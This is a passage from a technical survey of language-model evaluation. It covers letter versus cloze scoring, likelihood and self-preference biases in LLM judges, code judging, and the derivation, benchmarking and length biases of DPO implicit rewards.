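Letter scoring depends on a single token. A model tuned for conversation may put most of its probability on openings such as "The" or "Let's", so the evaluator compares the small probabilities left for the letters. The highest-scoring letter may differ from the one the model would give in a full answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) cites earlier studies that got higher accuracy by having the model write freely and using a second model to extract its choice. This takes more computation, and different second models can extract different answers.

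The main experiment in *Mind the Gap* concerns the space between "Answer:" and the answer letter. Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space before it. An evaluator can end the prompt with the space and score the letter alone, or end the prompt at the colon and score the letter with the space before it. Both methods appear in published studies and evaluation programs.

Scoring the space and letter together raised accuracy on MMLU for all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points and by about one point on average. It also changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space attached. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

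A likely reason is that tokenisers normally join a space to the letter after it, so models rarely see the two as separate tokens. A prompt that ends with a separate space is therefore unusual, and the probabilities after it are less reliable. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy better with the joined token in most cases. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 points to 1.7.

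When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before giving its letter, the difference in accuracy shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant. The difference disappeared when the labels were numbers, because the tokeniser splits the space from the digit in both cases. A small, known change to the prompt therefore fixes this problem, which is not true of most effects of wording on cloze scores. The problem still shows that a one-letter answer can be sensitive to its form. Letter answers are also subject to the position and label biases that PriDe was designed to remove.

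### Choosing a format while a model is training

A developer who wants to compare training texts needs a test that works on small, partly trained models, which are usually the worst at symbol binding. Qian and colleagues studied this situation with 26 models of two billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They scored 11 saved versions of each model from different points in training. They checked whether scores rise during training by taking the rank correlation between a model's score and the amount of text it had trained on. They measured separation from chance as the best model's lead over chance divided by the noise in the scores. They measured ranking consistency by how well the order of the models agreed from one saved version to the next.

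The separate criteria explain why cloze scoring's lead was smaller among the three larger models. Letter scoring's win rate rose from 33% to 71% on ranking consistency, but only from 2% to 30% on whether scores rise during training. Letter scoring was therefore a fairly stable way to rank the larger models but still a poor way to follow their progress.

The researchers also averaged each option's rank over all combinations of the other choices, on a scale from 0 to 1:

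| Choice | Two-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Hybrid format | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Letter scoring | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Divided by characters | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| No normalisation | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| PMI | 0.41 | 0.32 |

For the larger models, PMI did worse than no correction. The hybrid format shows the model the answer options without requiring it to answer with a letter. It performed almost the same as cloze scoring and was the best choice in Norwegian, the only language in which it could be tested.

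The strongest result came from replacing accuracy with the average probability of the right answer, without comparing it to the wrong ones. This measure did better in 93% of its comparisons for the small models and 63% for the larger ones.

However, two of the criteria favour that measure for reasons unrelated to knowledge. As a model learns a language, it will probably give more probability to any well-formed answer, so the score rises steadily even if the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The study also sets the chance level for this measure at zero, so any probability counts as better than chance. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup can do well on their criteria without being the most valid measure of quality. The study is good evidence of which scores give a smooth and stable signal during training, but it can't show which ones are free of the confounds discussed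 here.

### Reading a judge's score

When a prompted judge rates an essay or a summary, the evaluator normally uses the score the judge outputs, which is the most probable one under greedy decoding. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) show in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that this discards information. If a judge's most probable score is 5 for each of two stories, the output scores tie, but averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, might give 3.84 for one story and 3.31 for the other.

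The average was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When models rated single responses from 1 to 9 without an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ties explained most of the difference, since Llama's most probable scores were equal for 35% of the pairs. Asking for an explanation first concentrated the probability on fewer scores and often made the ratings less accurate, although small judges needed the explanation when they had to choose directly between two responses.

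The best way to use a judge is therefore often to read token probabilities again, this time for the judge's numerical rating instead of the text being rated. The rating is a short, common number whatever the text, so the text's own probability no longer enters the score directly. It could still affect the score indirectly if judges give higher ratings to text to which they assign higher probability.

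### Judges that overrate likely text

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this with texts that people had already rated. For each text $y$ written from an input $x$, they took its log-likelihood and the difference between the judge's score and the human one, after putting both scores on the same scale. Their bias score is the rank correlation between the two:

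$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\big(\log P(y \mid x),\; S_{\text{judge}}(y) - S_{\text{human}}(y)\big)$$

A positive score means the judge overrates likely texts compared with people. If people prefer likely texts to the same degree, the score is zero.

One of the tasks was to turn database entries into English sentences. The "after" columns show the effect of a remedy that Ohi and colleagues propose:

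| Criterion | GPT-3.5, before | After | Llama 2 13B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Before the remedy, both judges showed some bias on every criterion. The bias was strongest for relevance, which depends on the database entry, and weaker for fluency, which depends on the sentence alone. This makes sense because fluent sentences are usually likely ones, so a judge that rewards likelihood is partly rewarding fluency. Likelihood is a much weaker sign that a sentence reports the right facts.

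The correlations don't establish that likelihood itself affects the judges' ratings. The log-likelihood here is not adjusted for length, so a judge that undervalued long sentences would produce the same pattern. So would a judge whose relevance ratings were influenced by good style. GPT-3.5 also did not provide the probabilities, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead.

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues changed the eight human-rated examples in each judge's prompt, replacing randomly chosen examples with those on which the judge had been most biased. For GPT-3.5, the correlation with human ratings over all criteria rose from 0.48 to 0.58, while the overall bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. For Llama 2, the bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On a second task, grammar correction, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Unlike subtraction,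 this approach doesn't penalise a good text for being likely, but it requires human ratings.

### Self-preference and familiar text

Judges also tend to favour their own responses, a bias called self-preference. A simple explanation is that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, which usually includes their own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on conversations in which people had voted for one of two models' answers.

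One measure of self-preference is the rate at which a judge agrees with votes for its own answers, minus the rate at which it agrees with votes for the other model's. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes for the other model's, a difference of 52 percentage points.

Much of that difference could come from GPT-4 being the better model. Suppose its answer is really better in 95 of 100 pairs, and voters make the wrong choice 10% of the time. Voters then prefer the other answer in 14 pairs, but that answer is better in only 4.5 of them. A perfect judge would agree with 32% of those votes and 99% of the votes for GPT-4, which gives it a self-preference of 0.67. In the real data, voters preferred the other answer in 12% of pairs, close to the 14% in this example, so this possibility is hard to dismiss.

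Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, to look for a cause. Low perplexity means the text is familiar to the model. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with those of human voters. Four of the six judges they could test this way had a clearly stronger preference for the more familiar answer than the voters did, and so did newer Llama models. For most judges, this preference was about equally strong whether or not they had written one of the answers. The researchers conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text.

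GPT-4 was not among these judges because its perplexities were unavailable. The study therefore tested the explanation only in other models, even though GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference. It also didn't vary familiarity while holding an answer's content fixed, so some other feature of familiar answers could be responsible for the preference.

Later studies suggest that estimating how much familiarity raises a judge's ratings and subtracting that amount would leave much of the bias in place. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges choosing between answers in different languages. Their preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, a judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was in English.

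Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided unreliable votes by using requirements that a program can check. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed work, then divided this rate by its average rate for work by unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed and 1.9% of those that other models' code had failed, a ratio of 20.

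Strong models make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with each of three similarly capable models, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12. Self-preference was not universal, however. On a set of medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick was less lenient towards its own responses than towards other models'.

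They then took nine judges with public weights and divided the outputs into four groups by perplexity. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but it was 0.94 on a test of following instructions, which means no self-preference. The other groups had too few errors to be informative, and one uncertainty range ran from 0 to 44. Whether the judge recognised an output as its own made a clearer difference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for recognised outputs and 0.72 for the rest.

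Another test removed differences in wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models wrote no text, though each model's choices showed recognisable preferences. They then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them.

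Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. But some models made selections that nearly every judge liked, and some judges were stricter than others. The researchers adjusted for both and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings. The average advantage of a judge's own selections was then 0.003 points. This is compatible with the familiarity explanation, since no judge saw any wording of its own. It also supports the suspicion that simple comparisons count quality as self-preference.

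The judge gave selections an average rating of 4.9 when the prompt described them as its own and 4.5 when the prompt attributed them to "another language model". The real source made almost no difference. Hiding the source removes this bias, but a baseline computed from the text alone can't correct it, because the same selection gets different ratings under different labels.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate quality from self-preference by comparing a judge's ratings with those of three other models, which it treats as a gold standard. It finds that response style and the judge's later training both influence the bias. This method doesn't depend on human votes, but any preference the three models share with the judge will look like quality.

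### Judging code

Code allows a direct comparison of likelihood scoring and prompted judging, because evaluators can run a program to check whether it works. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on a set of programming problems. Prompted judges, especially larger ones, assessed model-written programs well but failed to distinguish correct programs from copies with a tiny error. Log-probability was worse at assessing the model-written programs, but it consistently scored correct programs above their faulty copies.

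The pairs suit log-probability because a program and its altered copy have nearly the same length, names and style, so most confounds cancel. Linguists use matched sentences for the same reason. Separately written programs differ in all of these ways. The altered token is also likely to be unusual in its context, so a model could give it a low probability without analyzing what the program does. High scores on such pairs therefore don't show that log-probability is a reliable way to judge programs in general.

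Some judges do detect small errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), four judges gave programs a probability rating before and after an edit. Edits that broke the program lowered the rating by 0.49 to 0.69 on average, and harmless edits lowered it by at most 0.09. Ranking real submissions proved to be a separate ability, so evaluators who have tested a judge on broken programs still have to test it on their own task.

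Other judges do react to harmless changes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, varied features such as variable names, comments and formatting without changing the program's behaviour, and found that the judges' assessments shifted systematically. The shifts persisted when the judges wrote test cases before scoring.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. It suggests, but does not test, the familiarity explanation that human code may look less natural to a model. One test would be to rewrite the human programs in a model's usual style without changing what they do.

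## The view that a preference-trained model contains its own judge

On one view, a model trained on human preferences already contains a judge. The training makes responses people like more probable and those they dislike less probable, so an evaluator can score a response by how much its log-likelihood rose during training. This method needs no judging prompt, so it avoids a weakness of prompted judges, whose verdicts can change when the prompt changes slightly.

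This is baseline subtraction with the reference model as the counter-hypothesis. The baseline is the log-likelihood of the same response to the same prompt under that model, which has not yet been trained on human preferences. Length, rare words and rival wordings should affect the two models' log-likelihoods almost equally, since the preference-trained model is a lightly altered copy of the reference model.

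### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. To turn such records into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

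$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use preference pairs, has two stages. Developers first train an explicit reward model on the pairs, then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the first stage. Its method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the pairs, and anyone with the policy and its reference model can compute a reward afterwards.

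### Deriving the implicit reward

A policy that only maximised a learned reward could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{P}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

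Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale them to sum to one:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

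Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the combined average turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals $P^*$, so the equation for the reward holds for the best policy.

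Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when they are compared:

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y_1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P^*(y_2 \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on this difference. DPO substitutes the difference into the formula, replaces $P^*$ with the current policy, and adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences. Each of the two terms on the right is an implicit reward.

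Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and two responses to the same prompt have these log-likelihoods:

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −40 | −50 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Second | −30 | −33 | 3 | 0.3 |

The first response scores higher, although the policy assigns the second about 22,000 times as much probability. The reference model assigned the second about 24 million times as much, and preference training reduced that ratio by a factor of about 1,100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 0.7 means that about 67% of people would prefer the first response.

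### What the identity assumes

The constant $Z(x)$ doesn't cancel between responses to different prompts. Suppose every response to an easy question is excellent, with a reward of 1, and every response to a hard question is useless, with a reward of 0. Since all responses to the same question have equal rewards, the best policy copies the reference model on both questions. Every response, excellent or useless, then has an implicit reward of zero. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reward models perform on altered inputs, accordingly drops the constant only when it compares responses to the same prompt. An evaluator can use implicit rewards to choose the best of several answers to a question, but not to find out which questions a model answers well.

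Preference pairs contain no information about this constant, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can express any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model, so dropping the constant does not affect how responses to one prompt are ranked.

As *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out, the derivation also requires both models to give every response a probability above zero. A harder requirement to meet is that the policy be the best one for the reward in question. Every policy is the best one for some reward, namely the one the formula returns, so an evaluator could subtract the log-likelihoods of two unrelated models and get a "reward" that has nothing to do with what people want. The result reflects human preferences only if people's choices roughly follow the Bradley–Terry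 formula, the pairs cover enough cases, and training finds the right policy.

If all of this holds, full subtraction is exactly right, even if the reference model already favours good answers. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor containing the whole reward, so dividing by those probabilities recovers the whole reward, apart from the constant. With a no-question baseline, by contrast, any quality in the baseline disappears from the corrected score.

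### Scores for each token and each step

After DPO, a developer has both the trained model and the reference model, so scoring a response takes one run of each and no further training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training pairs by the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. It argues that the implicit reward is updated as the policy changes, whereas a separate reward model has to score text increasingly unlike its training data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the rewards from one round of DPO in further training.

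A second attraction is that the reward splits into a separate score for each token:

$$r_t = \beta\big[\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

*From r to Q* (2024) provides theory for reading DPO's scores this way. Such scores would be useful for long reasoning, where one score for the whole response doesn't show which step went wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a process reward model as one that scores every step of a written chain of reasoning. Training one normally requires a label for each step. A common automatic method has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and counts the correct endings. For a solution with ten steps and eight endings per step, the model must write 80 endings.

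Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that labels for whole solutions can be enough. They add up the token scores as far as token $t$ and call the total $q_t$. Because the reward is a log-ratio of two language models, this total has an exact meaning:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. It lies between the ordinary average and the reward of the best ending, and is closer to the best when $\beta$ is small. Suppose correct solutions earn one point more than incorrect ones and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues use. Compared with a step from which the reference model never succeeds, a step from which it succeeds half the time is worth 0.97 points more, and one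 from which it succeeds 1% of the time is worth 0.77 more. The formula ranks these steps correctly but greatly compresses the difference between the 50% and 1% success rates.

Yuan and colleagues argue that their estimate of a step's value should be more accurate than automatic step labels, because it lies between one kind of label that underestimates the value and another that overestimates it. That doesn't strictly follow, since an estimate between the two can still be further from the truth than one of them.

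Their experiment is better evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Three language models then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 other problems, and the scorer chose the solution whose worst step scored highest. A single solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing with a scorer raised this as follows:

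| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit reward, trained with DPO | 50.4 |
| Implicit reward, trained on unpaired solutions with a standard classification loss | 48.4 |
| Implicit reward, trained with KTO, another preference method | 45.7 |
| Model trained on automatic step labels | 47.8 |
| Best of six existing reward models | 49.1 |
| Llama's own log-likelihood, before this training | 45.8 |

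Producing the step labels and training on them took about 39 times as much computation as the unpaired version, so the method is very efficient. But in the last row, the log-likelihood of an existing chat model, without a baseline, already provides more than half of the gain. Leaving out the reference model when scoring with the DPO-trained model also didn't reduce accuracy, so subtraction contributed little or nothing in this experiment.

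*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses implicit step rewards to help train a model. The method, PRIME, keeps updating the implicit reward model during reinforcement learning, using only the correctness of final answers. It then combines the step rewards with a reward for the final answer (as described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The resulting seven-billion-parameter model improved by 15.1% on average over its starting point and beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven reasoning benchmarks with 10% of the training data. The 15.1% gain covers the whole course of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much the step rewards added.

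Researchers have also extended implicit rewards to agents, which act in an environment over many turns. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) scores each action against the policy's previous version. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares a model such as Qwen3.5-9B with its base version, a comparison that needs no reward training. When the environment responds unpredictably, the paper's theoretical derivation leaves extra terms that don't cancel, but the paper still proposes the score as a practical signal.

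Even for ordinary text, the step scores are less reliable than the whole-response score. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the total for a complete response, whereas the evaluator applies the model to unfinished ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level scores often generalise poorly, and it assigns scores to whole turns of a conversation instead. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during a training run. The overall ranking of tokens moved closer to the final ranking, but the top fifth at earlier points had limited overlap with the final top fifth. An evaluator who uses these scores to find the decisive words may get different words from different saved versions of the model.

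### RewardBench and the missing reference model

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, ran an early large test of implicit rewards. Their benchmark contains prompts with a better and a worse response, and a reward model gets a point for scoring the better one higher, so guessing earns 50%. They scored 14 DPO models with the reference model and again with the policy's log-likelihood alone. These are some of the results, averaged over the four main sections, with the change in three sections when they dropped the reference model:

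| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

All 14 models did worse without the reference model, by between 4.5 and 18 points, which is strong evidence that subtraction removes a real confound. The differences between sections also make sense. Many safety items pair a refusal with a harmful answer that shares almost no phrases with it, so their raw likelihoods differ for many reasons unrelated to quality. In many reasoning items, a correct program is paired with a copy that differs by one or two tokens, so most confounds already cancel, leaving little for the reference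 model to remove. This may also be why the reference model mattered so little in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where all the solutions answered the same mathematics problem.

In the chat section, the Qwen models scored only 54% to 62% with the reference model, and 25 to 36 points higher when Lambert and colleagues left it out. Qwen's developers had not clearly documented which model they used as the reference, so the evaluation may have used the wrong one. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but incorrect reference model, accuracy fell to about chance.

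In the earlier example, if a slightly different reference model gave the two responses −47 and −38 instead of −50 and −33, their implicit rewards would be 0.7 and 0.8, and the second response would win. The score is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can reverse the ranking. Developers don't always release the right reference model. If it is missing, *Reward Auditor* treats its probability as 1 for every response, which leaves the policy's raw likelihood and all its confounds.

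### Implicit and explicit reward models on new data

The best explicit reward model in RewardBench's published comparison scored 89.0 overall, while Tülu 2 70B, the largest DPO model in the Tülu family, scored 76.1. The gap was wider on test sets from older preference datasets, where Tülu 2 70B scored 52.8% and leading explicit models scored 71% to 75%. But some explicit models had trained on data from the same sources as those test sets, and the models differed in size and starting point.

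Results on other benchmarks conflict. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and avoid favoring attractive style, found that DPO models did better than comparable explicit reward models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B averaged 55.4%, against 70.0% for the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of how a model computes its reward, because the training data also differ.

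In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by training both kinds of reward model from the same starting models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on the same preference data. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equally good, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

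The disadvantage appeared both when the prompts came from a new source and when a different model wrote the responses. It also affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, then measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's, after adjusting for length. The rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

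In Rafailov and colleagues' first test of how DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward, a DPO policy trained on summaries of forum posts also summarised news articles better than one trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the DPO policy's summaries to be as good as or better than human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for the other policy. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results, because a model can write good summaries and still rank other models' summaries badly. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the 3% disadvantage may have changed, though a finding about its cause should hold for longer.

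### Why length can survive the subtraction

Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes the usual penalty for length, because both models' log-likelihoods fall as a response gets longer. The result is a sum of per-token differences, which can still grow with length. If training raised the log-probability of each token by 0.05 on average, a response of 100 tokens would gain 5 and one of 400 tokens would gain 20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their implicit rewards would be 0.5 and 2.0, even if the responses were equally good.

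A policy's implicit reward for its own responses is positive on average and grows with each token, unless the policy and the reference model agree exactly. This is because the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's at each token, averaged over the policy's own choices, is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Responses from another source needn't show this pattern.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on responses from the training distribution. On responses written by the policy, length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. *LaSeR* (2025) scored 32 attempts by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B at a competition mathematics problem, using the model's base version as the reference. In every attempt, the implicit reward rose with the number of tokens, and longer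 attempts tended to finish with a higher reward. Since wrong solutions are generally longer than right ones in such tasks, *LaSeR* concludes that the implicit reward is unreliable for comparing solutions.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes how the same sum distorts training. If the preferred response is much longer, its extra tokens inflate its lead, and DPO comes to favour long, plausible responses over short, sound ones. A length penalty during training only partly helps. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the penalty shortened the policies' responses, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward in 11 of 12 penalised settings.

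*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, replaces the sum with the average difference per token. This is length normalisation again, and it can overcorrect as it does for raw scores. In the earlier example, if the first response has 50 tokens and the second has 12, the average differences are 0.2 and 0.25, and the second response wins. It should win if the first response's larger total came from length rather than quality, but the totals don't show which was the cause.

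### Learning to judge without learning to write

Length can't fully explain the weaker generalisation, since reworded responses cause trouble even when they are about as long as the originals. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. An explicit and an implicit reward model can share a starting model, data and training loss, and differ only in how they turn the model's calculations into a score.

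An existing explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. Raising a response's reward means raising its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. For many tasks, such as proving a theorem, producing an answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one in a large network is believed to be very hard. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit model's accuracy was 0.993 and the explicit model's was 0.980. Yet the implicit model could not generate any correct routes, even for networks in its training data.

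This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability, and a response can become much more probable yet remain extremely improbable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of one point requires a correct route to become about 22,000 times as probable relative to an incorrect one. If the reference model writes a correct route once in a trillion attempts, a 22,000-fold increase raises that to only about once in 45 million. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfect judge of this kind needn't write correct answers any more often than that.

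The experiment shows that an implicit reward model can learn to judge without first learning to write. Yuan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their DPO-trained scorer was the best at choosing solutions, but its own accuracy at solving the problems fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8% after. The KTO-trained scorer was the worst at choosing solutions and the only one that improved at solving problems, though only slightly.

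### Rewards that follow particular tokens

Razin and colleagues' own explanation concerns what each model learns from a single preference pair. A language model summarises the text it has read so far in a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model computes its score directly from the representation of the whole response. For simplicity, the researchers first assume that training leaves the representations themselves unchanged. One training step on a pair then changes the explicit reward of some other response by an amount proportional to

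$$\big\langle h_{\text{other}},\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is a response's representation and the brackets measure how closely two representations align. The reward rises if the other response resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one. The particular words matter only through the representations, so a paraphrase should benefit along with the original.

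For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the other response with a token in the training pair. Each pairing again contributes the alignment of two representations, here those of the text before each token, but multiplied by a coefficient. For a token $a$ in the other response and a token $b$ in the preferred one, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - P(a \mid \text{context of } b) - P(b \mid \text{context of } a) + \text{overlap}$$

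The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. It is calculated by multiplying the two probabilities of each possible token and adding up the products. Pairings with the rejected response have the opposite sign in the sum.

Suppose the preferred response begins with "Certainly", and the model gives "Certainly" and "Sure" a probability of 0.4 each there and some third word nearly all of the remaining 0.2. The overlap is then about 0.36. For another response that begins with "Certainly", the coefficient is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56, so its reward rises. For one that begins with "Sure", the coefficient is −0.44, so its reward falls. For one that begins with a word that makes no sense there, and so has almost no probability, the coefficient is about −0.04. The training step therefore lowers the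 reward more for a response that begins with the synonym than for one that begins with the nonsensical word.

This is another case of surface form competition, because raising the probability of one wording takes the most probability from its closest alternatives. Subtracting the reference model's score can't correct this, because the reference model stays fixed during training. The subtraction removes the wording effects that both models share but leaves those that preference training has added.

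Razin and colleagues also prove a result for the extreme case where the representations are fixed and every training response is a single token. An implicit reward model then learns nothing about unseen tokens, and its accuracy on pairs of them stays at 50%. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations are well organised. Real responses share many tokens with the training data, so the theorem establishes a mechanism but not how much it matters in practice.

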